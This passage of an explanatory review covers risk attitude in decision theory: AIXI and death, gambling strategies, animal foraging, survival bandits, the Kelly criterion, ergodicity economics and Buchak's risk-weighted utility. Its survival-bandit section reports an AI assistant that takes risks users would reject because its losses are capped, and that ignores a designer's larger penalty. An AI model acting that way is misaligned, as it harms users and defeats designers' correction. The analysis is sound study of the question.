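The same effect changes how much risk an agent accepts. Suppose an agent has 10 steps left and can either earn a sure 0.5 on each or take a gamble that kills it at once with probability p and otherwise pays 0.6 per step. It should gamble if 6(1 − p) is more than 5, which means p below about 17%. If the designer adds 1 to every reward, the limit falls to about 6%. If the designer subtracts 1 instead, the agent should gamble whatever p is, and certain death would give it the highest total. Adding a constant to every reward would not affect the agent's choices if it couldn't die and the run had a fixed length.

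Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safety device, because an agent that became capable enough to destroy itself would do so. They concede that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

Their other main result is that surviving danger makes AIXI more confident that it is safe. For example, suppose an agent gives equal probability to two environments that are identical except that one is safe and the other kills it with probability 0.1 on each step. After surviving 20 steps, it gives the dangerous environment a probability of 11%, and after 50 steps about 0.5%. If the environment really is dangerous, the risk on the next step is still 10%. No experience can correct the agent's belief, because the only evidence for danger would be its own death. If AIXI keeps surviving, its estimate of the risk along the path it follows goes to zero, whatever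 the true risk.

It is reasonable for the agent to treat its survival as evidence of safety, since only 12% of agents in the dangerous environment survive 20 steps and 0.5% survive 50. But early boldness tends to make survivors bolder, so those in the dangerous environment will be too bold. An agent that has always kept away from a cliff gets no such false reassurance, because it is just as likely to survive on safe ground whether or not the cliff is deadly. It can go on believing that a fall would kill it.

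*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) questions whether the missing probability should count as death. A program that stops making predictions might be a poor model of a world that carries on, and the missing probability would then represent ignorance. The paper considers an agent that allows for every way of assigning this probability to possible futures and values each policy by the worst assignment. If 0 is the lowest possible reward, the worst assignment gives the missing probability to futures where the reward is 0 forever, so the agent values each policy as it would if the missing probability meant death.

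If the lowest reward is above 0, interpreting the missing probability as death or as ignorance can lead to opposite choices. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each use of action 2 has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has a weight of 2^(−t). Always choosing action 1 has a value of 1. If ending means death, always choosing action 2 has a value of 2/3, so the agent should choose action 1. If ending means ignorance, the worst future still gives a reward of 1 on every step, which raises the value of action 2 to 4/3, so the agent should choose action 2. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, and they add that treating it as ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. They also generalise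 AIXI so that a designer can assign a utility to every history, including those that end early, and explicitly decide how bad it is for the agent to die.

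## When does taking risks pay?

An agent that neither likes nor dislikes risk can still do best by taking a lot of it, or as little as possible. In the 1960s, Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied a gambler who has 10 units and needs 20. The gambler makes even-money bets, wins each with probability p, and stops at 20 or 0. Anything less than 20 is worth nothing to the gambler, so the value of a betting strategy is its probability of reaching 20.

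### Bold and timid play

Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, compares two strategies. A bold gambler always stakes everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. A timid gambler always stakes one unit. With 10 units, the bold gambler settles the matter in a single bet and succeeds with probability p. A timid gambler who starts with x units and needs a units succeeds with probability

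((q/p)^x − 1) / ((q/p)^a − 1), where q = 1 − p and p is not exactly one half.

| Chance of winning each bet | Bold play succeeds | Timid play succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 18/38 (a bet on red at American roulette) | 47% | 26% |
| 0.52 | 52% | 69% |

The difference comes from the total amount staked. At roulette, the casino keeps an average of 2/38 of every unit staked. The bold gambler stakes 10 units once and loses about 0.5 on average, while the timid gambler makes about 92 one-unit bets and loses about 4.8. Since the gambler ends with either 20 units or nothing, the chance of success is the average final fortune divided by 20, which is 9.5/20 for bold play and 5.2/20 for timid play. When p is 0.52, each unit staked gains 0.04 on average, so the timid gambler benefits from making about 95 bets instead of one.

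Siegrist sets out a test for whether a strategy is the best possible. Let V(x) be its chance of success from a fortune of x. The strategy is optimal if the gambler can never gain by making one different bet, of size y, and then going back to the strategy:

pV(x + y) + qV(x − y) ≤ V(x) for every fortune x and every allowed bet y.

If no single departure helps, no series of departures can either. For example, a timid gambler with 10 units and p at 0.52 would lower the chance of success from 69% to 65% by staking 5 on the first bet and playing timidly afterwards. At roulette odds, a bold gambler who staked 5 first would lower it from 47% to 46%.

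The test leads to two general theorems. Timid play is optimal if p is at least one half and bets must be whole units, and bold play is optimal if p is at most one half. In a favourable game with no minimum bet, the gambler can make success almost certain by betting small enough amounts. With p at 0.52, the gambler succeeds 83% of the time with half-unit bets and 99.97% of the time with tenth-unit bets. A designer who had to fix the size of an agent's bets in advance would therefore need to know little more than whether p is above or below one half.

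Bold play is optimal in an unfavourable game, but other strategies can be equally good. A gambler with 7.5 units who wants to reach 20 could stake all 7.5, or could stake 2.5 first and, if that bet wins, stake the resulting 10. At roulette odds, both plans succeed 34% of the time.

Whether bold play is optimal also depends on the rules of the game. Schweinsberg (2018), in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, reports that bold play remains optimal in unfavourable even-odds games if the target rises with inflation or the gambler prefers to reach it sooner. But it may not be optimal if the casino limits the size of bets. Suppose the target is 100, the limit is 30 and the gambler has 49. A bold gambler stakes 30. If he loses, he has 19 left, and three wins in a row would take him to 38, 68 and 98. If he stakes 29 instead and loses, he has 20 left, and three wins would take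 him to 40, 70 and 100. Staking 29 is better if wins are rare enough. Schweinsberg proves that bold play is never optimal in an unfavourable game when the limit is an irrational fraction of the target. Dubins showed that bold play can also be suboptimal if the chance of winning changes with the gambler's fortune.

The best level of risk can also depend on opponents. *Two-person red-and-black stochastic games* (Secchi, 2016) finds much the same pattern as Dubins and Savage did when a second player tries to stop the first from reaching the target. But *A new class of probabilities in the n-person red-and-black game* (2021) constructs games with several players in which bold play is best when the game is favourable and timid play is best when it is unfavourable.

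So far the gambler could place any number of bets. A deadline can also reverse the advice, because timid play is slow. If the gambler with p = 0.52 may bet only ten times, unit bets reach the target only if all ten win, which happens 0.14% of the time, while one bold bet succeeds 52% of the time.

### Hungry animals

A small bird that must eat enough by dusk to survive a winter night has both a target and a deadline. Suppose it needs 100 units of food and can choose between a steady source and a variable one with the same average. The day's total follows a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 5 at the steady source and 20 at the variable one. The bird's chances of surviving are then as follows:

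| Average intake for the day | Steady source | Variable source |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 98% | 69% |
| 90 | 2% | 31% |
| 10 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

In 1981, David Stephens stated the energy-budget rule that an animal should avoid risk if it expects to meet its energy needs and seek risk if it expects to fall short. Variation can only hurt a bird whose average food intake is enough, but a bird whose average is too low needs a lucky, above-average intake to meet its needs.

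The evidence that prompted the rule came from yellow-eyed juncos, a North American songbird. Thomas Caraco and colleagues let the birds choose between a feeder that always gave the same number of seeds and one that gave a varying number with the same average. According to *Irrational risk aversion in an ant*, the utility curve inferred from their choices was concave when the birds had plenty of energy, meaning they preferred the steady feeder, and convex when they were short of energy, meaning they preferred the variable one. *Risk-sensitive foraging in a tropical lizard* calls this the first experimental evidence that birds' food choices depend on variability as well as on the average.

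Later experiments have supported the rule less well. *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings*, published in 2018, notes that extensive testing has found only weak support for the rule, and considers whether biological age might explain some of the remaining variation. A 2025 study, *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, let rats choose how long to stay at places with steady or variable rewards. The rats spent less time at the variable places when quick travel between places made food easy to get, but treated both kinds alike when travel was slow. A poorer environment made them less averse to risk, as the rule suggests, but didn't make them seek it.

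Part of the trouble may be that the rule is too simple. In a revision described in the ant study, Lim and colleagues argue that animals should be indifferent to risk when their energy budget is very low or very high, and that the best risk attitude changes continuously in between. The bottom row of the table shows why, since a bird that expects 10 units when it needs 100 will almost certainly die at either feeder. An experiment that compares very hungry animals with very well-fed ones could therefore find no preference in either group even if the theory is right. The revision could explain some of the negative results, but it also makes the theory harder to test, because researchers seldom know exactly how much an animal needs or expects to find. The rule's logic is sound for any agent with a known target and deadline, but it is much less certain how closely real animals follow it.

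### Agents that can go broke

The gambler and the bird care only about reaching a target. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) instead studies an agent that wants as much total reward as possible but has to stop if its resources run out. The model extends the "survival bandit", a bandit problem with a budget that changes with each reward, positive or negative. If the budget reaches zero, the run ends and the agent doesn't have to make up any shortfall.

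An agent with budget b therefore never loses more than b, whatever the outcome. If R is the reward on paper, the agent experiences max(−b, R). Jarne Ornia and colleagues split the value of an action into two parts:

value = expected capped reward now + expected value of the remaining rounds, counted only if the agent survives.

The cap on losses gives an agent reason to take risks because it removes the worst losses, but the agent also has reason to be cautious because it collects nothing more once it goes broke.

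The main example is an AI assistant whose budget is its user's patience. A very dissatisfied user counts as −100, a dissatisfied one as −20, a neutral one as 1 and a satisfied one as 10. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extremely detailed one.

| Action | Possible outcomes | Expected reward | Expected reward with a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | Always 1 | 1 | 1 |
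| Moderate answer | 10 with probability 0.9, −20 with probability 0.1 | 7 | 8 |
| Detailed answer | 10 with probability 0.95, −100 with probability 0.05 | 4.5 | 9 |

With a budget of 10, the assistant can lose at most 10, so a loss of 100 is no worse for it than a loss of 20. Either one ends the conversation. The moderate answer is then worth 9 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, and the detailed one 9.5 − 0.05 × 10 = 9. If only one round remains, the assistant should give the detailed answer, even though a person who bore the full loss would prefer the moderate one. By the same calculation, the detailed answer is better for any budget below 50.

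The final round can even be worth more to an assistant with a smaller budget. It is worth 9 to an assistant with a budget of 10 but only 7 to one with a budget above 50, because the richer assistant has more to lose.

Survival matters more when many rounds are left. An assistant with a budget of 10 needs at least 21 to survive a dissatisfied user. It can get there with 11 requests for detail, which earn only 1 each but carry no risk, or with two successful detailed answers, which are quicker but carry about a 10% chance of losing the user on the way. The quicker route is better only when the rest of the conversation is short. Jarne Ornia and colleagues find that the assistant stops choosing the risky answer somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds.

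They prove conditions for three kinds of behaviour:

- **Risk neutrality.** If the budget is large enough, the agent takes the action with the highest expected reward. The budget it needs for this shrinks as the end approaches, because there are fewer rounds in which to lose money.
- **Caution.** At low budgets, the agent takes the action that is most likely to keep it going if this action's advantage in survival probability is at least (e + h − l)/h. Here e is the immediate reward it gives up, and h and l are the most and the least that the remaining rounds could be worth, depending on its budget.
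- **Risk seeking.** With a low enough budget and little time left, the agent takes the action with the best upside and ignores how bad the downside is.

Suppose the safe action gives up 8 units now. If the remaining rounds are worth between 970 and 1,000, an advantage of 3.8 percentage points in survival probability is enough to guarantee that the safe action is better. If they are worth between 70 and 100, the guarantee requires an advantage of 38 points. These conditions are sufficient, but they can be much stricter than necessary. In the assistant's last round, for example, the detailed answer is better than the moderate one for any budget up to 50, but the risk-seeking theorem guarantees this only for budgets up to 0.5.

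In this model, "cautious" means maximising the chance of survival, not having a concave utility function. The agent's utility is always linear, and its risk attitude comes entirely from its budget and horizon.

The cap also makes the agent hard to correct. Suppose the designer tries to discourage detailed answers by changing the penalty for a very dissatisfied user from −100 to −1,000. The true expected reward of a detailed answer falls to −40.5, but an assistant with a budget of 10 still values it at 9, because it doesn't bear losses beyond 10. A bonus of more than 8 for a neutral outcome does work, making asking for more detail the best choice in the last round. The designer can reward asking separately because it never leads to the same outcomes as a detailed answer. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that a designer can rule out an unwanted outcome in this way if some safe action shares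 no outcomes with the action to be avoided, but they warn that many problems have no such action.

They solved three problems by computer, working backwards from the last round: the assistant, a problem with ten randomly generated actions, and a choice between a sure 1 and a coin toss that wins or loses 10. In the first two, agents with low budgets took risky actions when few rounds remained and gave up reward for safety when many rounds remained. In the third, the sure payment has both the higher average and the lower risk, so an agent that paid its own debts would never toss the coin. But with a budget of 1 and three rounds left, the average final budget is 6.88 if the agent tosses first and 6.50 if it takes the sure payment first. These results illustrate the theorems more than they test them, because they follow from the assumptions, including that the agent knows all the probabilities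 and has a single resource.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave the coin problem to five language models, all since superseded. They were testing whether such behaviour appears at all and say they did not aim for statistically significant results. With ten rounds left, every model took the sure payment, which is correct. With three rounds left, the three reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3) chose the coin when allowed to think as long as they needed, and the sure payment when asked for a quick answer. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash again chose the sure payment.

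The prompt told the models to maximise expected returns, so the trial mainly tested whether they could calculate those returns, rather than whether more reasoning gave them a taste for risk. Their calculations weren't always sound. In its answer for ten rounds, Gemini 2.5 Pro left out the fact that the budget caps the loss. It still reached the right choice, but the same reasoning would have given the wrong one for three rounds. The quick answers probably also came from comparing the uncapped averages of 1 and 0, rather than from an aversion to risk.

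### When gains compound

The assistant can win the same amount in a round whatever its budget, but an investor who loses half their money has half as much to invest next time. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out in 1956 how much to stake in cases like the investor's.

Suppose an agent bets at even odds, wins with probability p, and always stakes a fraction f of its wealth. A win multiplies its wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over a long run of bets, the share it wins approaches p, so the average growth in the logarithm of its wealth per bet approaches

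g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

The slope of this curve is p/(1 + f) − (1 − p)/(1 − f). Setting it to zero gives p(1 − f) = (1 − p)(1 + f), and therefore

f = 2p − 1.

Under the Kelly formula, an agent that wins 60% of its even-money bets should stake a fifth of its wealth each time, and one that wins 55% should stake a tenth. At roulette odds the formula gives a negative number, so the agent shouldn't bet at all. Dubins and Savage's gambler should stake everything at those odds, because the gambler needs 20 units and has no better way to get them.

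The best stake is sensitive to p, as these growth rates per bet show:

| Fraction staked | Growth if p = 0.6 | Growth if p = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.88% | 0.38% |
| 0.10 | 1.50% | 0.50% |
| 0.20 | 2.01% | −0.01% |
| 0.40 | −0.24% | −4.48% |

If an agent stakes 0.2 because it believes p is 0.6, but p is really 0.55, its wealth will typically fall by about 13% over 1,000 bets. An agent that stakes 0.1 will typically multiply its wealth by 150 over the same bets. The opposite mistake, staking 0.1 when p is 0.6, is less serious because it still gives three quarters of the best growth rate. Someone unsure of p should therefore stake less than the formula gives for their best guess.

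For other odds, the fraction of its wealth that the agent should stake is the average profit per unit staked divided by the odds (Ziemba, 2016, *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*). A bet that wins 57% of the time at even odds and one that wins 19% of the time at five to one both make an average profit of 14%, but the agent should stake 14% of its wealth on the first and only 2.8% on the second.

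Even the best stake can turn out badly. Ziemba reports 1,000 simulated runs, each starting with 1,000 units and consisting of 700 bets with an average profit of 14% per bet.

| | Full Kelly stake | Half the Kelly stake |
|---|---|---|
| Median final wealth | 17,269 | 8,043 |
| Lowest final wealth | 18 | 145 |
| Runs that ended above 1,000 | 87% | 95% |
| Runs that ended above 100,000 | 16.6% | 0.1% |

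Ziemba recommends that investors consider betting less than the full Kelly amount, and describes betting about 15% of it himself on futures. But he also lists successful investors who seem to bet close to the full amount.

### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson argued for decades that none of this gives everyone a reason to use Kelly's rule. Ross (1999) explains that the dispute started with the result that an investor who maximises the growth rate will, with probability one, eventually outperform anyone who follows a significantly different strategy. Some writers concluded that any other choice would be irrational. Samuelson's *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979) accepts that someone who follows Kelly's rule would almost surely beat him if they played for long enough. But his *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971) rejects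 the idea that maximising the growth rate also comes close to maximising expected utility for everyone.

If p is 0.6, an agent that stakes everything on each of ten bets has a 99.4% chance of going broke and a 0.6% chance of ending with 1,024 times its starting wealth. Its average final wealth is 6.2 times its starting wealth, compared with 1.5 times for the Kelly bettor. As the number of bets grows, the Kelly bettor becomes more likely to finish richer than the other agent, but its average wealth falls further behind. An agent whose utility is linear in wealth should therefore stake everything each time, even though it will almost certainly end up with nothing.

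Samuelson also objected on behalf of more cautious people. In letters to Ziemba, he described three investors with different utility functions. They divide their wealth between cash and a stock that is equally likely to quadruple or to fall to a quarter of its value:

- Tom's utility is the square root of his wealth, and he should put everything in the stock.
- Dick's utility is the logarithm of his wealth. He should put half in the stock, as Kelly's rule advises.
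- Harriet's utility is −1 divided by her wealth, and she should put two ninths in the stock.

These proportions stay the same however many times they repeat the investment. If Harriet copies Dick, she will probably end up richer, but the bad outcomes matter so much to her that her expected utility falls. As Samuelson put it in the earlier essay *Risk and Uncertainty*, a virtually certain gain is still not certain, and the improbable loss may be very large.

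Ziemba concedes that Samuelson's points are correct but thinks they are compatible with using Kelly's rule carefully. He cites Harry Markowitz, who traced the disagreement to what an investor's utility depends on. Kelly's rule becomes optimal in the long run if utility depends on the rate of growth, but it need not if utility depends on final wealth, however long the game lasts.

*On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that the rule's advantage appears after a moderate number of plays when risk is low but can take far longer to appear when risk is high. With p at 0.6, an agent that stakes the full Kelly fraction of 0.2 needs about 1,000 bets to have a 95% chance of being ahead of one that stakes half as much. An agent that will make only 50 bets therefore has little reason to choose a strategy for its long-run results.

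### Ergodicity economics

The physicist Ole Peters argues that economists went wrong earlier, when they took expected values as the natural starting point. He calls a quantity "ergodic", in a different sense from the previous section, if its average over a long time for one individual equals its average over many individuals at one time. Wealth that compounds isn't ergodic. If p is 0.6 and everyone stakes 0.4 of their wealth on each bet, the average wealth of a very large crowd grows by 8% per bet. But a typical member loses 0.24% per bet and has about 9% of their original wealth left after 1,000 bets. A few enormous winners account for the crowd's growth, and any one person is very unlikely to be among them.

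Peters concludes that an individual should maximise the growth rate of their own wealth over time. When gains compound, this is Kelly's rule. The logarithm in that rule then comes from the way wealth grows, not from the person's tastes. Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, extend the idea to other utility functions, which they interpret as the result of other ways wealth can change. Peters (2011), in *Menger 1934 revisited*, applies it to the St. Petersburg paradox, a game with an infinite expected payoff that few people would pay much to play. He also claims that the mathematician Karl Menger's well-known argument against logarithmic utility contains errors.

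Many economists were unimpressed. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares the two theories on a standard problem. An investor divides wealth between a safe asset that returns r and a risky one with an expected return of μ and a volatility of σ, and keeps the proportions constant. If the risky share is θ, the long-run growth rate is

r + (μ − r)θ − σ²θ²/2,

which is highest when θ = (μ − r)/σ². This is the share that Peters recommends. Expected utility theory, with the most widely used family of utility functions, recommends (μ − r)/(γσ²), where γ measures the investor's aversion to risk. The two agree when γ is 1, which is logarithmic utility. If the risky asset returns 5 percentage points more than the safe one and has a volatility of 20%, Peters's investor puts 125% of their wealth in it, borrowing the extra quarter. An investor with a γ of 2 puts in 62.5%, and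 one with a γ of 5 puts in 25%.

Toda mainly objects that ergodicity economics makes few testable predictions. He gives the example of an investor who earns an income, spends some of it and saves for retirement. He says that any first-year doctoral student could formulate this problem with standard theory, but that Peters and his collaborators have offered no solution. He adds that other economists have criticized the only experiment Peters cites in his best-known paper.

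"Pseudoscience" seems too strong. Toda himself says one could check whether investors choose the share (μ − r)/σ², and this prediction is easier to refute than the standard theory's, which leaves γ free. The better objection is that the prediction is narrow and probably false as a description, since people who face the same markets hold very different portfolios. Samuelson's argument also counts against it as a recommendation, because Harriet has no reason to adopt Dick's stake just because her wealth compounds.

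Both sides accept that compounding changes what an agent should do if it is judged by its typical result over a long run. Suppose an agent wins 60% of its bets at even odds, and its designer gives it one unit before every bet and collects whatever it has afterwards. A loss can't reduce its next stake, so it should stake the whole unit every time. Over 1,000 bets it will gain 200 units on average and is almost certain to make a profit. If the designer instead lets the agent keep its winnings and bear its losses, staking everything each time will almost certainly leave it with nothing within a dozen bets.

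## What does decision theory say about risk attitude and free information?

Decision theorists have argued mainly about which risk attitudes are rational in themselves. This is a different question from which attitude best serves a fixed goal in a given environment. The answer to the latter can depend on the odds, since the gambler in the previous section should bet boldly at roulette odds but would need different advice at better ones. But no fact about the stock could show that Harriet, the most cautious of Samuelson's three investors, minds bad outcomes too much.

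### What the axioms leave open

The standard theory comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proposed axioms for a rational agent's preferences among gambles with known probabilities. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, summarise them as follows:

- **Completeness.** Given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or ranks them equally.
- **Transitivity.** If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
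- **Independence.** If it prefers A to B, then mixing each of them with the same chance of a third option C doesn't reverse the preference.
- **Continuity.** If it prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

An agent that satisfies all four axioms acts as if it assigned a utility to each outcome and maximised expected utility. In 1954, Leonard Savage derived both the agent's utilities and its probabilities from its preferences.

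The axioms restrict how preferences relate to one another, but they allow utility to curve in any way as money increases. Suppose an agent can have 40 for sure or a 0.5 chance of 100. With square-root utility it takes the 40, and with linear utility it takes the gamble. If the square-root agent learns that the chance of winning is actually 0.7, it should switch to the gamble, which now has an expected utility of 7, compared with 6.3 for the sure 40. Observations can therefore correct an agent's beliefs about the outcomes of its choices, but they can't show that its utility should have been linear.

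Sunehag and Hutter's own axioms are stricter, because they take the reward as given. Their agent accepts or refuses contracts whose reward depends on some event. If it refuses a contract, it must accept the reverse. It must also accept the sum of any two contracts it accepts, and it must never accept a sure loss. Suppose it considers heads and tails interchangeable, and refuses a bet that wins 11 on heads and loses 10 on tails. It must then accept the reverse, which loses 11 on heads and wins 10 on tails, and, because the two sides are interchangeable, also a bet that loses 11 on tails and wins 10 on heads. Together these two bets lose 1 whichever way the coin falls, so the axioms make it irrational to refuse the original bet, and they require the agent to maximise expected reward.

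A cautious person would refuse both the original bet and its reverse, which violates the axioms. These axioms suit a designer whose reward already measures everything that matters, but they give a cautious person little reason to change, because they come close to assuming risk neutrality.

How much caution expected utility theory allows also depends on what "utility" means. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, distinguishes a formal meaning from a substantive one. Many economists use the formal meaning, in which utility is just a number that represents an agent's preferences, so the utility curve can bend simply because the agent is cautious. In the substantive meaning, utility measures how far an outcome achieves the agent's goals, and expected utility theory then rules out any further aversion to spread in utility itself.

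Thoma argues that designers of artificial agents usually adopt the substantive meaning without discussing it. They write an objective function that scores outcomes and build an agent to maximise the expected score. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) point out in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that such an agent treats two actions with the same expected utility as equal, even if one is far more variable than the other.

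### Giving bad outcomes more weight

People don't always choose as the axioms require. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, discuss a problem that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. It is easiest to follow as a lottery with 100 tickets, of which the agent holds one:

| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Ticket 90 | Tickets 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
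| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $1 million | nothing | $5 million |
| C | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| D | nothing | nothing | $5 million |

Most people prefer A to B and D to C. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference means that 0.11 times the utility of $1 million is greater than 0.10 times the utility of $5 million. The second means the opposite, so no utility curve for money fits both. The two choices differ only in what tickets 1 to 89 pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same under both options. Under the independence axiom, they therefore shouldn't affect which option the agent prefers.

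The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that allows these preferences, called risk-weighted expected utility (REU). List the possible utilities from worst to best as u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on. The value of a gamble is then

REU = u₁ + r(chance of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(chance of at least u₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

The agent counts the worst outcome in full, then adds each successive improvement weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², improvements count for less and the agent is risk-averse. It values an even chance of 0 or 100 units of utility at 0 + 0.5² × 100 = 25, instead of 50. If r(p) = √p, the agent is risk-seeking and values the same gamble at about 71.

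Squaring the probabilities is equivalent to playing the gamble twice independently and counting only the worse result. The worse result is 100 only if both plays yield 100, which happens a quarter of the time. This weighting is separate from the curvature of the utility function, because the 100 is already measured in utility.

REU can explain the usual choices in Allais's problem. Suppose $1 million is worth 1 unit of utility and $5 million is worth 2. With r(p) = p², option A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.990, so the agent prefers A. Option C is worth 0.0121 and D is worth 0.02, so the agent prefers D.

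Buchak argues that two people can want the same things equally, agree on the probabilities, and still reasonably differ about how to pursue what they want. One may think it better to secure something fairly good than to have only a chance of something excellent. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of two travellers who are alike in how much they hate waiting in airports and how much they hate missing flights. One arrives three hours early and the other arrives one hour early.

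One reply is that the early traveller also hates the stress of having little time to spare, which expected utility theory can count as part of the outcome. Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer to keep risk attitude separate from the value of outcomes, because combining them in a single number can obscure why someone made a choice. For example, one person may avoid a popular restaurant because she might not get a table, and another because he dislikes the food. Stress is a fair explanation when someone feels it, but if the theory's defenders could explain any choice by adding a feeling, the theory would no longer rule out any choice.

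REU faces a more serious difficulty when decisions come in stages. Suppose the agent chooses A, then learns that its ticket isn't one of the first 89. It may now swap its sure $1 million for B, which has a 10/11 chance of paying $5 million. Swapping is worth (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65 and keeping the $1 million is worth 1, so the agent swaps. But an agent that always swaps at this point has in effect chosen B, which it ranked below A. It would therefore pay a small amount in advance to remove the option to swap. An agent that satisfies independence never has this conflict between its plan and its later preferences. Buchak's agent could stick to its plan, but only by making a choice that looks worse to it at the time.

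### Does repetition make caution irrational?

There is also a practical argument for risk neutrality. If an agent takes many independent bets and the results add up, its average result per bet approaches the expected value. An agent that repeatedly declines favourable bets will therefore almost certainly end up behind one that accepts them.

Samuelson criticized a version of this argument in his 1963 essay on what he called the fallacy of large numbers. He had offered a colleague a bet on a coin toss in which the colleague would win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept 100 such bets. The series has an expected profit of $5,000 and about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money.

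Samuelson proved that these answers are inconsistent for an expected utility maximiser who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to. Whatever happened in the first 99 bets, such a person would refuse the 100th, so he should prefer 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning he should prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none. Playing 100 bets makes the average result per bet more predictable, as its standard deviation falls from $150 to $15. But the standard deviation of the total rises to $1,500, and the largest possible loss rises to $10,000.

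The proof is correct, but its assumption about wealth is very strong. Someone with logarithmic utility would accept the single bet at any wealth above $200. An agent with the exponential utility −exp(−ax) has the same attitude to a bet at every level of wealth. But if a is large enough for it to refuse Samuelson's bet, it would also refuse to risk losing $145 on a coin toss that could win it a billion dollars. Few people are that cautious, so the colleague's mistake may have been refusing the single bet rather than accepting the hundred.

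He could also have been following Buchak's theory. If utility is linear in money and r(p) = p², a single bet is worth −$25 and the series of 100 is worth about $4,150. An agent who evaluates the series as one large gamble therefore refuses a single bet but accepts the series. Samuelson's proof doesn't apply here, because it removes one bet at a time, and that step relies on the independence axiom, which Buchak's theory rejects.

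The argument from repetition assumes that the bets are independent, that gains don't compound, that the agent can't go broke, and that it knows more bets are coming. If all 100 bets depended on the same coin toss, the series would win $20,000 or lose $10,000, and Buchak's agent would value it at −$2,500. If gains compounded, the agent should use the Kelly calculations. If it could go broke, it might have to stop betting before its wins and losses averaged out.

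### When looking first is always right

An agent's preferences about risk don't affect whether it should take free information, as long as it maximises expected utility. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof of this in 1967. Suppose the agent can make an observation o before choosing an action a. Write p(o) for the probability of each observation, and U(a | o) for the expected utility of an action once the agent has made that observation. If it doesn't look, it has to choose one action for all cases, so the best it can expect is

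the maximum over a of Σ p(o) U(a | o).

If it looks, it can choose a different action after each observation. Its expected utility is then

Σ p(o) × (the maximum over a of U(a | o)),

which is also the formula that Simeone gives for a risk-neutral agent that acts on what it observes. After each observation, the best action for that observation is at least as good as the one the agent would have chosen without looking. Averaging over observations can't reverse this, so the second quantity is never smaller than the first. It is larger if some possible observation would make a different action strictly better.

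Opening the door described at the beginning gives a reward of 27 in environment A and 0 in B, while the safe path gives 10 in either. Suppose A and B are equally likely, and a free sensor identifies the environment correctly 80% of the time. If it indicates A, opening the door has an expected reward of 21.6, so the agent opens it. If it indicates B, opening the door has an expected reward of only 5.4, so the agent takes the safe path. The sensor raises the agent's expected reward from 13.5 to 15.8. A sensor that is right 60% of the time neither raises nor lowers it, because the agent would open the door whatever the sensor indicated.

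Looking first when looking is free is therefore the best disposition in every environment that meets the theorem's conditions, whatever the curvature of the agent's utility function and whatever the probability of A. But the guarantee applies to expected utility calculated with the agent's own probabilities. If the agent trusts a sensor that is actually wrong 80% of the time, it averages only 7.7. The buddy environments discussed earlier don't contradict the theorem, because looking isn't free when the environment punishes an agent for it.

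When information isn't free, the right amount to gather depends on the environment again. In the example, the 80% sensor is worth 2.3 when the odds are even, so the agent should use it only if it gives up less than that to do so. If A has a probability of 0.9, the sensor is worth nothing, because even after a warning A would still be likely enough to justify opening the door. Information isn't free in bandit problems either.

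Information can also harm an agent when other people know that the agent has it. Suppose two farmers know that exactly one of their crops will survive, with equal chances, and that the surviving crop will be worth 100. Each farmer's utility is the square root of what he receives. Without a deal, each expects 5 units of utility, so they agree to share the crop and get 7.1 each. Now suppose the first farmer can find out beforehand which crop will survive, and the second knows this. The second won't agree to share, because the first would want to share only if his own crop was going to fail. Both then expect 5 again, so the free information leaves the first farmer 2.1 units worse off. This harm comes from the second farmer's reaction. If the first could look in secret, he would share only when his crop was going to fail, and would average 8.5.

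Buchak's agents can have reason to refuse free information even when nobody else is involved. Suppose that before choosing between A and B, the agent can learn whether it holds one of the first 89 tickets. As before, if it learns that it doesn't, it will choose B. Looking therefore gives it the same chances as choosing B from the start, which it values at 0.990. Choosing A without looking is worth 1, so it should decline to look. But it should agree to learn its exact ticket number, because it could then choose B only when B pays $5 million, which is worth 1.01.

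Buchak argues that refusing evidence can be rational in such cases, while her critics see this result as a reason to reject the theory. The agent in the example refuses the evidence to protect its plan from a later self that would take the gamble. This is understandable, but it means such an agent has no general rule in favour of looking first, even when looking is free and its probabilities are right.

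### Whose risk attitude should an artificial agent have?

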